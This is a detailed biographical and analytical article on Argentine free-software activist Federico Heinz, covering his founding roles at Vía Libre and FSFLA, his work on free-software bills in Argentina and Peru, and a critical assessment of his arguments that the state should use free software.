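# Federico Heinz, Argentine free-software activist and co-founder of Fundación Vía Libre

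## Who is Federico Heinz, and what posts has he held?

Federico Heinz is an Argentine programmer and long-standing advocate of free software. In 2000 he co-founded Fundación Vía Libre, a non-profit organisation in the city of Córdoba, and he presided over it for more than a decade. In November 2005 he became the first president of Free Software Foundation Latin America (FSFLA), whose board he left a year later. He later worked as an engineering manager at Google in the United Kingdom. He is known largely for helping legislators. According to Wikipedia's *Federico Heinz*, he worked with members of parliament in Argentina and Peru to draft and defend bills requiring free software throughout public administration.

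Free software is software whose licence lets anyone run, inspect, change and share it. "Free" refers to freedom, not price, and the Spanish term *software libre* avoids the ambiguity. In practice, inspecting or changing a program requires its source code, the form people write and read before a computer translates it into machine instructions. The translated form, known as object code or binary code, runs just as well but is very hard for people to read. FSFLA (2006), in a newsletter editorial on copyright, called it incomprehensible to most people. Sellers of proprietary software usually deliver only this form. Their licence lets the user run the program but reserves inspection, change and copying to the owner, so a customer who finds a fault has to wait for the owner to repair it.

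*El software libre y su difusión en la Argentina* (Zanotti, 2017), a sociological study of the country's free-software groups, describes proprietary and free software as rival economic models. Proprietary software companies treat software as a commodity and earn their income from licences or patents that restrict its use, while free-software programmers treat it as a common good. Zanotti loosely places free code in the public domain, but most free programs remain under copyright, which their authors use to grant everyone permission to use, modify and distribute them. The best-known free-software licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same permissions.

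### Programming work and Google

Heinz's early career is barely documented. The fullest outline, and the only source for several details, is The Org's *Federico Heinz*, an undated profile on a website that compiles company staff lists. According to the profile, he holds a computer science degree from the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba, contributed to software companies in Germany and Argentina, and consulted for a supermarket chain, Supermercados Americanos. His projects ranged from device drivers, which let an operating system control hardware, to mission-critical healthcare applications. The profile lists 30 years of experience in software development and Unix administration, but because it is undated, that figure does not show when he started.

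The same profile lists him as a site reliability engineering manager at Google. Site reliability engineers write and run the software that keeps large online services working. Wikipedia likewise places him at the company's UK office. Neither source gives a starting date, and both may rely on the same self-description, so Wikipedia may not independently confirm the profile. Wikipedia also describes him as fluent in German, which is consistent with the years of work in Germany but doesn't prove them.

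The source for when his activism began is somewhat better. *Argentina Copyleft! Neue Spielregeln für das digitale Zeitalter?* describes Heinz in its notes on contributors as a programmer committed to promoting free software since the mid-1990s. The book is the German edition of an Argentine essay collection to which he contributed, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party. Contributors often supply their own notes, but the foundation had worked with him and had reason to know him.

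The same note contains a more surprising claim, that Heinz was the official spokesman of the GNU project, the effort begun by the American programmer Richard Stallman to write a complete operating system out of free software. Neither The Org nor Wikipedia gives Heinz this title, and FSFLA did not use it when it announced his presidency. It may refer to permission to give talks on the project's behalf, a much smaller role than sole spokesman. The title is best left off a list of his offices until GNU's own pages confirm it.

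### The founding of Vía Libre

Zanotti dates Vía Libre to 2000 and traces it to a group close to GRULIC, the free-software user group of Córdoba. Such user groups were informal and were not legal entities. Their members kept in touch through mailing lists, gave talks and held festivals where they installed free programs on visitors' computers. Zanotti explains that their lack of legal status became a difficulty because a company or ministry that wants to work with volunteers needs a counterpart able to sign an agreement. Activists therefore set up associations and foundations beside the groups, which shared some of the same people but kept a good deal of autonomy from each other. Vía Libre was an early example. Software Libre Argentina (SOLAR), an association of users and developers, started its activities in 2003, and Wikimedia Argentina followed in 2007.

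Legal status allowed Vía Libre to manage money, take on larger projects and deal with state bodies, all of which would have been hard for an informal group. It also allowed Heinz to approach legislators as the president of a registered organisation.

Sources differ on Heinz's role in founding Fundación Vía Libre. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls him the founder, Wikipedia calls him a co-founder, and Zanotti credits the group around GRULIC. "Co-founder" fits the three accounts best. Neither Wikipedia nor the Heinrich Böll Foundation names any other founders.

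Fundación Vía Libre says on its Mozilla Data Collective page that it began by promoting free software as a tool for spreading knowledge and for sustainable development. The development aim was partly economic, as members argued that Argentina should reduce its technological dependence and make its local software industry more competitive. Zanotti cites a 2006 text by Heinz for this point. Heinz and Da Rosa also co-wrote a practical guide to choosing and applying free software in Latin America and the Caribbean, which UNESCO published in 2007.

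### President of FSFLA, 2005–2006

Work on a regional organisation began in late 2004, and the organisers first announced it publicly in mid-2005. It formally launched that November in Rosario, during the fifth Jornadas Regionales de Software Libre, an annual conference that moved between Argentine cities. FSFLA (2005) announced that its council had chosen Heinz as president, the Brazilian Alexandre Oliva as secretary and Beatriz Busaniche as treasurer. The other council members were Enrique Chaparro, Mario Bonilla, Fernanda Weiden and Juan José Ciarlante. The organisation was the fourth in a network that began with Stallman's Free Software Foundation in the United States in 1985 and later added sister foundations in Europe and India. Georg Greve, president of the European foundation, attended the launch.

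FSFLA was not legally constituted at any point during Heinz's time on its board. FSFLA (2005) still described him as president-elect in its December newsletter, which reported that the Heinrich Böll Foundation's regional office had invited him to Mexico for a week of work. The founders had meant to register FSFLA as a foundation in Argentina early in 2006, but they found that circumstances there would prevent it from operating in other countries, especially Brazil, and had to rethink the plan and the bylaws. FSFLA (2007) still expected to gain legal existence in January 2008.

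Much of his visible activity in 2006 concerned the third version of the GPL, which the Free Software Foundation was then drafting in public. That April, FSFLA coordinated workshops at an international conference on the draft in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Heinz sat on a panel there about the international implications of a worldwide copyright licence, which has to work under many national copyright laws. FSFLA reported that he also travelled with Oliva to the third conference in the series, in Barcelona.

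FSFLA (2006) listed Heinz with Busaniche and Ciarlante as a lecturer in Mendoza in mid-October. The three covered the new licence, the technical locks that publishers put on digital works, and a European project called SELF. Later that month he joined a panel in Mar del Plata on copyright and access to culture. The newsletter also announced that he would attend CaFeConf, the conference of the Buenos Aires user group, on 10 and 11 November.

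A few weeks later, in December 2006, FSFLA announced that Ciarlante, Busaniche and Heinz were leaving the board "because of work-related and personal reasons", to concentrate on other projects. It wished them well and hoped they would continue to contribute. A month later, FSFLA wrote that it had lost three valuable members just as it was trying to reach more countries, and admitted that this had slowed it down significantly. Chaparro and Bonilla left the council in the same year, leaving only Oliva and Weiden of the seven founding members.

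In August 2007 Oliva told the website Blue GNU that most of the organisation's initial participants had moved on to other interests and that rebuilding began in late 2006, according to the passage reproduced in Linux Today's *FSF Latin America Experiences Revival* (Smith, 2007). FSFLA's board used harsher wording in *Argentine peace* (2009), an open letter to Argentine free-software and human-rights groups, writing that "insurmountable internal differences" had forced a restart one year after the founding.

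These explanations can all be true, since people who have fallen out with colleagues often leave for reasons that are reported as personal. The blunter phrase, though, comes from a reconstituted board that wanted to set itself apart from the organisation's first year, and the board did not say who had disagreed with whom, or about what. The abandoned registration in Argentina is one documented difficulty of that year, but no source connects it with the departures. Heinz does not appear to have given a public account, and there is no basis for assigning him a side in a quarrel.

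He seems to have kept no formal tie to FSFLA. It has board observers, a role intended partly to keep former members in touch, and its about page lists Busaniche and Bonilla as observers but not Heinz.

### European projects and the end of his presidency

Meanwhile, Vía Libre had become a partner in EU-funded research. It belonged to the consortium behind FLOSSWorld, an international study of free and open-source software led by the University of Maastricht. From 2006 to 2008 it was a partner in SELF, which collected teaching materials on free software and open standards, and in February 2008 it joined FLOSSInclude.

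Heinz's role in these projects is harder to establish. The Org credits him with leadership roles in international research projects on open standards but does not name the projects. SELF is the most likely candidate, given its subject and the lectures in Mendoza. There is evidence that the foundation participated in FLOSSWorld, but none that Heinz held a particular post in it.

The date Heinz left the presidency of Vía Libre is also uncertain. The Heinrich Böll Foundation still called him president in the German *Argentina Copyleft!*, and Zanotti dates the Argentine collection of that name, by Busaniche, Pagola and colleagues, to 2010. Its table of contents lists at least three essays by Heinz, including one on software and copyright. He was therefore probably president until 2010 or later, which agrees with The Org's "over a decade". Busaniche was president by December 2020, and no available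 biography gives Heinz a later role in the foundation.

Vía Libre's work had broadened well before Heinz left. In 2003 it took part in the Geneva phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference, and over the following years it published books on patented seeds and restrictions on digital works as well as on software. A participant in its events explained the broader focus to Zanotti by saying that what happens with software also happens with music, video and the spread of knowledge in general. The foundation then took up privacy and surveillance, campaigned against levies on storage devices, and in 2011 became an Argentine affiliate of Creative Commons, which offers standard licences for sharing cultural works. It now defines its purpose as defending fundamental rights wherever digital technology mediates them.

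The foundation recently added artificial intelligence to that programme. It developed EDIA, a tool for examining bias in language models, which are systems trained on large collections of text to produce text. *Beatriz Busaniche*, a short biography from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, identifies her as Vía Libre's executive director and the manager of its projects on artificial intelligence, free software, electoral technology and data protection. Neither The Org nor Wikipedia connects Heinz with EDIA, and the credit belongs to the foundation's later team.

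## What did he do for the free-software bills in Argentina and Peru?

Heinz helped draft an Argentine free-software bill as a member of Proposición, a public mailing list whose members then advised the Peruvian congressman Edgar Villanueva. The politicians filed the bills, and the list's members worked on the wording. No one involved credits Heinz alone with writing any article of a bill or any letter. His clearest individual contribution is to a Peruvian bill, whose official justification reuses passages from a paper he published in 2001.

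### The Argentine bill

Proposición grew out of a user group for Linux, the best-known free operating system. Moisset (2002), who writes as one of Proposición's first members in *El papel de la comunidad como promotora del Software Libre*, dates it to late 1999. Chan, in *Coding Free Software, Coding Free States*, a study of the Peruvian campaign, calls Heinz a co-founder. She believes activists founded the group to support a bill already before the Argentine Congress, but Moisset's first-hand account dates it to before any such bill existed.

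The first bill, 5613-D-00, came from outside Proposición. Marcelo Dragan, a deputy for Tierra del Fuego, filed it in 2000 after learning about free software through channels that Moisset describes as independent of the group. García's University of Buenos Aires thesis, *Software libre y de código abierto en el Estado* (2020), traces his motive to a licensing dispute. Several state agencies faced legal complaints for running proprietary programs without paying for them, and the head of one of the organisations that complained put the national state's total debt at $35 million. Under Dragan's short bill, state bodies were to give priority to open programs.

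Dragan then contacted Fundación Vía Libre and asked it to gather supporters and help plan how the policy would work. By March 2001 the foundation was the link between the deputy and Proposición. List members found gaps and imprecise wording in the bill, which then went through several rounds of redrafting. After a few members "had hacked up some text, we brought it back to the list", Heinz told Chan in 2003, and the others criticised it until they reached something acceptable. He compared this to programmers building an application together over the internet.

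One intermediate draft survives in English. In April 2001 an activist using the name TrixX posted it on the technology site Slashdot, under the title *Free Software Law in Argentina*, and asked readers for comments. It already required state bodies to use "only" free programs, whereas Dragan had asked that free programs get priority. TrixX wrote that the activists had suggested many of the changes, so the stricter rule probably came from them. The draft contained no exceptions and no consequence for officials who ignored it. Commenters raised both points, and the next version filed in Congress dealt with them.

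Dragan filed that version in 2002 as 0904-D-02, together with two Peronist deputies from his province. The text, reproduced in Dragan (2004), *Política de utilización de software libre por el Estado nacional*, required all three branches of the national government, its decentralised agencies and companies with majority state ownership to use free software exclusively. It defined a free program by six permissions that the user must receive at no extra cost:

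- to run the program for any purpose;
- to obtain its source code;
- to inspect how it works;
- to reuse any part of it;
- to make copies and distribute them publicly;
- to modify it and distribute the result under the original terms.

The bill also defined an open format as a way of encoding data that has complete public documentation, at least one full reference program with public source code, and no restrictions on writing other software that uses it.

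An agency could depart from the rule only when no free program met its need. If no proprietary program met it either and the agency had to have one developed, the new program had to be free. If a suitable proprietary program did exist and the agency could show it was short of time, it could ask the Chief of Cabinet's office for a permit. It had to look first for a program that met every condition for free software except permission to distribute modified versions, and the permit for this could be permanent. If there was none, it had to choose a program with a free equivalent at an advanced stage of development, on a permit that expired once the free one could do the job. Only then could it choose another proprietary program, on a two-year permit that it could renew only if the market still offered no satisfactory free alternative. Every permit required the agency to store its data in open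 formats.

Public universities could also seek permits for research directly tied to a particular program. The Chief of Cabinet's office had to publish its reasons for each exception. If a proprietary program would handle confidential or critical data, the office also had to publish a report on the risks. Each agency's head and chief technical officer shared liability for compliance. The executive had 180 days to set the timetable for the transition.

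The bill lapsed without a vote. In March 2004 Guillermo Cantini, a deputy for the city of Buenos Aires, refiled it as 1280-D-04, and it lapsed again two years later.

Dragan started the legislation and kept it before Congress, while the Proposición list did most of the work of making it precise. Heinz belonged to the list and headed the foundation that connected it to Dragan, so he was probably close to the negotiations, but Moisset names only the foundation. Enrique Chaparro, later Heinz's colleague on the FSFLA council, also helped, and his share is just as hard to determine as Heinz's. Moisset notes that the list kept a public archive of the discussion, which would be the place to check who proposed which clause.

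### Bill 1609 and its Argentine text

Villanueva introduced Bill 1609 in the Peruvian Congress in December 2001. It required free software throughout government, except where no sufficiently developed free program existed. According to Chan, the original justification was dependence on foreign technology. Because new releases were frequent, agencies had to choose between buying licences again, running outdated programs and copying programs illegally. The bill cited a government study that estimated 90% of the programs in state use were pirated.

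In Vernon's *An Interview with Dr. Edgar Villanueva*, published in *Linux Journal* in 2002, Villanueva says that Richard Stallman suggested the contact with the Argentines. He acknowledges "the great efforts of Enrique Chaparro, Federico Heinz", all the members of the Proposición list, the Córdoba user group, Vía Libre, and Dragan and his team, and adds that their experience contributed to Peru's. Antonio Ognio of the Peruvian Linux Users' Group told the magazine that his group had also advised on the wording of some of the more sensitive passages.

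Stallman was lukewarm about such laws. Chan quotes him telling a reporter in 2001 that they were not the help activists most wanted from governments, and that governments would do more good by dropping software patents and bans on reverse engineering.

By the time of the interview, Villanueva had a revised bill in committee as number 2485. The English text in the Open Source Initiative's *Peru's Bill* (2009) is dated 9 April 2002 and is probably that revision. It follows the Argentine bill closely, with the same six permissions, ranking of permits, two-year limit and 180 days for the executive. Moisset confirms that the Argentine text was the basis for bills in Peru and Colombia. The Peruvian version left out the rule that newly developed programs must be free, and it exempted security and defence bodies from publishing risk reports.

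The justification attached to this version brought Heinz's own writing before the Peruvian Congress. Its list of three risks to public data and its passages on dependence and local programmers match his *Razones por las que el Estado Debe Usar Software Libre* (2001) almost word for word. Heinz is the paper's only listed copyright holder, but its licence let anyone reuse it, so another activist could have copied the passages into the justification.

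### Microsoft's letter and Villanueva's reply

On 21 March 2002, two weeks after a forum on the bill in Congress, Juan Alberto González, the general manager of Microsoft Peru, wrote to Villanueva with the company's objections. Villanueva answered on 8 April. The Open Source Initiative, a US organisation that approves open-source licences, hosts both letters in English as *The Microsoft FUD letter to Peru* (2009) and *Peru answers MS FUD* (2009). "FUD" stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt, and the titles show that the host sides with Villanueva.

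| González's objection | Villanueva's answer |
|---|---|
| Compulsory free software breaches equality before the law and freedom of enterprise. | The bill binds only state bodies. It sets out how suppliers must provide software, and any company may do so, Microsoft included. |
| It makes public purchasing discriminatory and uncompetitive. | Every buyer sets conditions. Small producers could compete on technical merit, whereas proprietary formats trap users with one supplier. |
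| It discourages the companies that invest and create jobs, in favour of a model that mainly creates service work. | Software firms in developing countries already earn most of their income from services and custom programs, and demand for these would grow. |
| It ignores dangers to security, warranties and intellectual property. | Nobody can verify the security of code that is closed to inspection. Proprietary warranties usually cover only a defective disc. Copyright protects most free software too. |
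| Free software is not free of charge, and buying software is only 8% of the total cost of using it, according to the research firm Gartner. | The bill never claims that it is free of charge. Savings are a marginal benefit, and the state would need free software even if it cost more. |
| If free software meets the state's needs, the market can choose it without a law. | Doing the job is not enough. The licence must also let the state guarantee the integrity, confidentiality and accessibility of citizens' data. |

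Villanueva's constitutional answer is his best, because governments routinely attach conditions to what they buy, and a condition on the licence excludes no company by name. The condition would still have affected firms that depend on selling licences far more than others, and he conceded that the multinationals would probably lose some income if they refused to adapt. His answer on security is weaker in one respect, because he called it well known that free programs have fewer faults and get faster repairs but offered no study as evidence. González was no more careful when he cited the "complete collapse" of a school project in Mexico without giving figures.

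The reply also changed the argument for the bill. The original text had stressed dependence on foreign companies, but Villanueva now began with what the state owes its citizens, namely access to public information, the permanence of public data, and security. Heinz explained the group's thinking to Chan in similar terms, saying that a company answers only to its shareholders, but "we're all shareholders" in the state.

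Villanueva signed the letter, but accounts of who wrote it differ. Chan, who interviewed Heinz, says that Villanueva asked Proposición for guidance and that the group collectively wrote the ten-page reply. Moisset, writing in the year of the exchange, reports only that some members advised Villanueva on the drafting. Heinz may well have been one of the advisers, since Villanueva thanked him by name, but neither Chan nor Moisset names him as an author, so the letter shouldn't be listed among his works.

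The bill became famous after Peruvian activists put the correspondence online. Slashdot and the English-language technology press picked it up, and volunteers translated the reply into more than a dozen languages. Heinz told Chan that the group had never expected international attention. Meanwhile, Microsoft tried to influence the government directly. In July 2002 President Alejandro Toledo met Bill Gates at the company's headquarters and received a donation of $550,000 for government projects. Chan reports speculation that the donation had secured the bill's rejection. There is no proof of that, and Congress kept debating the proposals for another three years.

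### The Peruvian law of 2005

Congress finally passed a different measure. Congreso de la República's *Diario de los Debates* (2005), the official record of the session of 22 September 2005, shows how the compulsory rule was dropped. The chair of the education committee told the chamber that the institutions consulted, including business associations, had all opposed it on economic, legal and labour grounds. The finance ministry suggested that the state should at most prefer free software. Villanueva acknowledged that he had first proposed compulsory use and that years of committee work had produced a consensus on "technological neutrality", under which the state favours neither kind of licence.

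Congressman Javier Diez Canseco argued that neutrality made no sense, saying that a health ministry would not declare itself neutral between branded and generic medicines. He asked for a preference for free software when offers were otherwise equal, but the committee did not add one. Congress approved the text by 61 votes to none.

The Peruvian Congress's *Ley Nº 28612*, published on 18 October 2005, regulates how the state chooses software. Before an agency uses or buys licences, its IT office must report on which type of licence best suits the need, comparing market prices and the costs and benefits over the short, medium and long term. The agency must publish the report on its website unless national security requires secrecy. Agencies may not buy hardware that ties them to one type of software unless the IT office certifies that nothing else is available. The head of the agency and its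 IT chief are liable for breaches.

| | Revised bill, April 2002 | Law 28612, October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on agencies | Use free software exclusively | Compare licences before choosing |
| Proprietary software | By permit, usually temporary | Allowed if the report favours it |
| Open formats | Required for every permit | No requirement |
| Published documents | Reasons for exceptions, risk reports | Evaluation reports |

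Some of the Argentine wording became law in Peru. The law defines free software by four permissions that repeat phrases from Dragan's 2002 text. But the terms "free software" and "proprietary software" appear only in the article that defines them, and no duty in the law depends on the distinction. The Open Source Initiative's page on the Villanueva letter still has a banner saying that Peru "has passed this law", which is wrong on the central point.

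Still, the law had some practical effect. The government had 60 days to issue regulations and issued them the following year, in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Reglamento de la Ley Nº 28612* (2006). In 2019 the justice ministry still listed the law among the legal bases of its software rules, the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos' *Directiva para uso del software legal* (2019).

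### What followed in Argentina

Argentina passed no national free-software law. García counted twelve bills between 2000 and 2020, from all the major parties, and every one failed. Several reused the text that Proposición had helped to write. Eduardo Macaluse's 2006 bill kept its rule requiring only free software, and Pablo Javkin's 2014 bill used its definitions. Others went back to giving free software priority. Senator José Manuel Cano's 2011 bill moved further from Dragan's aim and copied the neutrality clauses of the Peruvian law word for word. That law was a compromise based on a draft that had originally come from Argentina.

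Cities and provinces did more. In November 2004 Río Grande, in Dragan's home province, passed an ordinance requiring the exclusive use of free software, the earliest such measure that García found. Two weeks later Rosario passed one modelled on Dragan's 2002 bill. By 2011, 95% of Rosario's municipal servers ran free software, but only 60% of its workstations had free desktop tools and 25% had a free operating system. The ordinance was only part of the reason. In *Políticas de software libre en el estado argentino*, Castello, Bollo and colleagues (2012) found that the city had used free software on its servers since 1995 and had technical staff who already knew and favoured it. They also called Rosario an isolated example that few other public bodies had copied.

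In the province of Santa Fe, a strict law achieved little without that groundwork. The province adopted a law preferring free software in 2004 and voted unanimously in 2010 to make its use compulsory. The executive had 90 days to issue the regulations but still had not done so ten years later, and García reports that the province was still acquiring proprietary programs. Río Negro chose a gradual migration in 2012.

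National policy had by then moved to "public software", software that the state owns and shares among its agencies. In 2011 the Chief of Cabinet's office created a unit to promote it and to list the software agencies already had. The change of name matters because software owned by the state can be either free or proprietary.

The province of Buenos Aires illustrates the difference. *Public Software Strategy in the Province of Buenos Aires* (Millo, 2025), written by a provincial government official, describes a programme dating from 2020 with a catalogue of more than 100 systems. Its licence transfers programs without charge, but only for non-commercial use. Dragan's definition would have ruled out that limit because it required permission to run a program for any purpose. Millo acknowledges that agencies duplicate one another's work, that central coordination is missing, and that only a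 small part of the province's software has reached the official repository. He proposes an office for open-source programs, a survey of existing systems and a larger role for small local companies. These were still plans in 2025, and they apply to one province, whereas Dragan and Proposición had sought a national obligation.

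## Why does he say the state must use free software, and does the argument hold?

Heinz argues that the state keeps records that belong to its citizens, and that it cannot protect them with programs it isn't allowed to inspect or repair. He made this argument in 2001 in *Razones por las que el Estado Debe Usar Software Libre*, which concluded that every area of public administration should use only free software. Parts of the Peruvian bill drew on this paper. He returned to the subject in a guide for UNESCO and in a later essay. The argument is strong on open data formats and on the state's need to have its programs repaired. It is weaker on security, and it does not justify a rule without exceptions.

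### The argument of the 2001 paper

Heinz begins with what a customer actually buys. The owner of a book can lend it, resell it or quote from it, but someone who "buys" a program usually gets only permission to run it, errors included, on a particular computer. The argument then has four steps:

1. The state must store and process information about citizens, and its relationship with them depends on keeping that information private and intact.
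2. The data face three risks. Unauthorised people may read them (leakage), authorised people may become unable to read them (loss of access), and unauthorised people may alter them (manipulation).
3. Once the data are electronic, the software that processes them determines how exposed they are.
4. Only inspection can show whether a program does its job and nothing else, and only someone with the right to modify it can remove a fault. Proprietary licences withhold both rights, so the state needs free software.

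A customer who can neither inspect nor modify a program has to trust the supplier, each of its employees and the governments it operates under. Heinz accepts that a ban on inspection may be reasonable for a game. He considers control over software a convenience for a private business but crucial for the state, because the data it handles belong to the citizens.

The third step is too strong. A clerk with a valid password can leak a tax file from any system, and an office that keeps no backups can lose its data under any licence. Software is only one source of risk, so free software can reduce only part of the risk. How much depends on the fourth step, which Heinz supports with two cases.

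### Interbase and the "NSA_KEY"

Interbase was a database system that the US company Borland sold under a proprietary licence. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and about six months later a programmer found a back door in it, a built-in account whose fixed name and password ("politically" and "correct") opened any Interbase database. Every version since 1994 had contained it. Heinz writes that the intention was undoubtedly malicious, and suspects a programmer who acted without the company's permission.

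The source he cites does not support this. *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001), a security notice from the CERT Coordination Center, traces the account to Borland's own maintainers and describes its technical purpose. *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (2001), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, explains the problem they were trying to solve. Interbase kept its users' passwords in an Interbase database. The program had to open that database to check a password, but it could not open it without checking a password first. The maintainers got round this with a fixed account, which was a very bad solution.

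Heinz overlooked better evidence from the same episode. In *The Borland Back Door*, the programmer Jim Starkey (2001) described a second hidden function, which could delete a database while the server was running. Borland's quality-assurance department had asked for it in 1994, and according to a comment in the code, no customer should ever know about it. In this case, staff deliberately hid something from paying customers. After he and his colleagues failed to reach any responsible manager at Borland, Starkey also wrote a tool that removed the back-door password from installed copies. But he pointed out that anyone who had listed the readable text inside the closed program would have seen the two suspicious words.

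The other case concerns Microsoft's Windows NT operating system, which accepted additional encryption modules only if Microsoft had signed them digitally. It checked the signature against a public key stored in the system. Researchers found a second key beside the first. Microsoft then released an update without removing its internal labels, which revealed that the second key's name contained "NSA", the initials of the US National Security Agency. Heinz writes that Microsoft never satisfactorily explained the name and did not indicate what the key was for. He concludes that a cautious institution must assume the agency has complete access.

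Microsoft had explained both points. In a press statement, Microsoft (1999) said that it owned the key and had not shared it with anyone, and that the name came from the NSA's role as technical reviewer for US export controls. In a longer bulletin, which nettime's_digestive_system (1999) reposted in *Digest*, the company described the key as a backup in case a disaster destroyed the primary one. ITPro Today's *Are There Back Doors in Microsoft's Operating Systems?* relayed the objection that Windows had no way to revoke a compromised key. That is a good criticism if someone steals the primary key, but it matters less if a fire destroys it.

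Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, rejected the back-door theory. He argued that the NSA could more easily have persuaded Microsoft to sign a module for it, and would probably not have named a secret key after itself. He thought the key might belong to the NSA, but for installing strong encryption on its own computers.

Nobody showed that the NSA held the matching private key, but Heinz is right that outsiders could not verify Microsoft's denial. Source code would have shown what the key did, though not who held its private half. The right to modify the software is more useful here, since a government with a free licence could have deleted the key and built its own copy. About a decade later, in *Öffentliche Verwaltung braucht Freie Software*, Heinz still gave the key as an example of what security agencies can press companies to build in, although the evidence had not become any stronger.

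### Does anyone inspect the code?

The right to inspect a program does not ensure that anyone will inspect it. Heinz anticipates this objection in the 2001 paper and replies that published code is constantly in view of qualified professionals, so malicious functions are far harder to hide even if the user never looks for them.

Schneier agreed with half of that. He considered open code necessary for good security, because testing whether a program works cannot show whether it is secure, and only repeated examination by experts can. But he warned that publishing code does not ensure that experts will examine it, and said he could name a dozen open security libraries that no one had ever evaluated. He also did not think open code was any safer than closed code when first written. It becomes safer if people find and fix its flaws quickly, but finding them can take years. Heartbleed, a flaw that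 exposed the memory of web servers, was in the free encryption library OpenSSL for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. A government that wants the benefit Heinz describes has to pay for some of the inspection itself.

The state also has to make sure that the program it inspected is the one it runs. Computers run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code and which da Rosa and Heinz (2007), in *Guía Práctica sobre Software Libre*, call virtually impracticable to modify. An agency that studies the published source code but installs a ready-made copy has not checked what it runs. It can mostly solve this problem by compiling the code itself and controlling who may change the installed copies. Free licences allow this, but it takes staff and procedures that the 2001 paper does not discuss. The same problem arises with voting machines.

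### Vendor dependence

A user depends on a vendor when they cannot change supplier without losing data or paying a prohibitive cost. Heinz's paper describes how an office becomes dependent. The office computerises a task and soon cannot do it any other way. The program stores the results in a secret format, so only the supplier can guarantee access to them. Rival programs may open the files, but they often lose images, fonts or other content.

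Network effects make this worse, because a program for exchanging documents becomes more useful as more people use it. Da Rosa and Heinz cite Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a communications system's value grows with the square of its number of users. According to Heinz, suppliers adopt secret formats once they have a significant share of the market. People then choose Microsoft Word because everyone else has it, whatever its price or quality. The supplier can later release a version with a new format and withdraw the old version. Customers who were content with the old version must then upgrade to read their colleagues' files, and may need new computers as well.

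Heinz concludes that proprietary software inevitably leads to monopoly, but his own explanation points to a narrower cause, closed document formats. He writes that if Word always saved documents in a public format, which he considers perfectly feasible, users could choose whichever program suited them best. A rule requiring public formats would therefore remove much of the dependence without changing anyone's licence. The UNESCO guide's advice is consistent with this, since it recommends open formats even to organisations that have not decided to migrate.

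Whatever format the files are in, only the owner of a proprietary program may alter it, so the owner sets the price and deadline for repairs. A customer who pays for a new function does not own it, and the supplier can keep profiting from it elsewhere. With a free program, the customer can ask several firms for quotes, and the firm that does the work gets no exclusive right to the next job. This is the soundest part of Heinz's case, provided that competent firms exist.

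In The Standard CIO's 2011 interview *26 de abril festejar o discutir la propiedad intelectual*, Heinz said that free projects do not depend on a single company. He dismissed fears about the office suite OpenOffice after the software company Oracle took it over, saying that others would revive it. The guide advises more caution, recommending that readers check that a project has an active community of developers before they adopt it.

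Heinz's paper also shows how an agency can pass its dependence on to the public. AFIP, Argentina's federal tax agency, required certain returns in digital form and accepted them only from programs it supplied. The programs cost nothing but ran only on Windows 95, 98 or later. Heinz compares this to a rule that people may fill in paper forms only with a Mont Blanc fountain pen. The complaint is fair, because people had to use one company's product to meet a legal duty. But a free program written only for Windows would have caused the same problem until someone adapted it. AFIP could also have solved the problem by publishing the format of the returns, so others could write programs for other systems.

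### The child recorded as German

Heinz gives an example from the passport system of the Argentine Federal Police. An Argentine couple living in Germany have a child there. As Heinz describes it, Germany follows *jus sanguinis*, under which nationality comes from the parents and not the place of birth, so the child is not German. The child is not Argentine either, because it was born abroad, and is therefore stateless. Germany refuses to issue a passport. Argentina issues one, but the program requires a nationality and has no option for "stateless", so the child is recorded as German. Heinz remarks that "Hindu" would have been just as arbitrary. He concludes that a defect in a program has in effect changed the law.

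He gives no source for the case, and does not say who wrote the program or under what licence. The legal background is plausible. Parents can request Argentine nationality for a child using a form from the Argentine embassy in Berlin, the Cancillería argentina's *Nota Solicitud de Opción por la Nacionalidad argentina*. They fill in the child's present nationality only "if applicable", so the paper form allows for a child with no nationality, the case that the program left out.

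Later passport rules show why a wrong entry matters. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto 261/2011* (2011) transferred responsibility for passports from the police to the civil registry. Under the decree, minors born abroad to an Argentine parent are entitled to a passport, which must state a nationality and counts as proof of it unless there is evidence to the contrary. The decree came ten years after Heinz's paper, so it isn't evidence of what the police program did. But under a rule like this, officials could accept the false entry as correct, and the family would have to disprove it.

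The example shows how a list of options on a screen can override a legal category. A clerk who could have written the right answer in the margin of a paper form has to choose a wrong one from a closed list. But the example does not show that the licence caused the error. If the police owned the program, they could already have added the missing option. If a supplier owned it, a free licence would have let the police hire someone to add the option, but a contract requiring the supplier to correct legal errors could also have got it added. Under any licence, someone in the police would have had to notice the problem and pay for the correction. The state therefore needs the power to correct any program that applies its laws, and a free licence is one way to get it.

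### What the UNESCO guide adds

da Rosa and Heinz give five reasons for using free software in public administration: security, lasting access to information, transparency, cost and technological independence. Several come from the 2001 paper, but the example they use for transparency is new. Someone who signs a paper document can see the sheet under the pen. Someone who signs electronically sees a document on a screen and enters a password, and has no way of knowing whether the machine signed that document, a different one, or a second one as well. The authors conclude that the process deserves trust only if people can audit all the software and correct it. This explains the value of inspection better than the "NSA_KEY" story does, because it needs no suspicion about a particular company. A complete audit would still have to cover the copy on the signer's machine.

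They add that public records must remain readable for future generations, far longer than most suppliers support a product. They accept that by using free software the state saves licence fees but still pays for development, maintenance and training. They argue that this money stays in the country, creates jobs and partly returns as taxes, and that free software is the cheapest choice in the long run. The chapter has no figures to support that.

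Heinz had made a better economic argument in 2001. Argentina's provinces were all paying for expensive computer systems that did much the same work, and he suggested that they jointly finance one free system and share it. This would save money even if free software were no cheaper to write, because the provinces would pay once for a program that all of them may copy.

### From cost to republican principle

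Cost and security are secondary in Heinz's later essay, *Public Administration Needs Free Software*. He starts from the difference between private and public bodies. He argues that a company answers to itself, but a public administration's acts are public, so it must answer for them to the whole of society. He then argues that computers obey their programs, not their owners. One of his examples is an e-book reader that deletes books its user has paid for. The German version identifies the case as Amazon's removal of two George Orwell novels from its Kindle readers in 2009.

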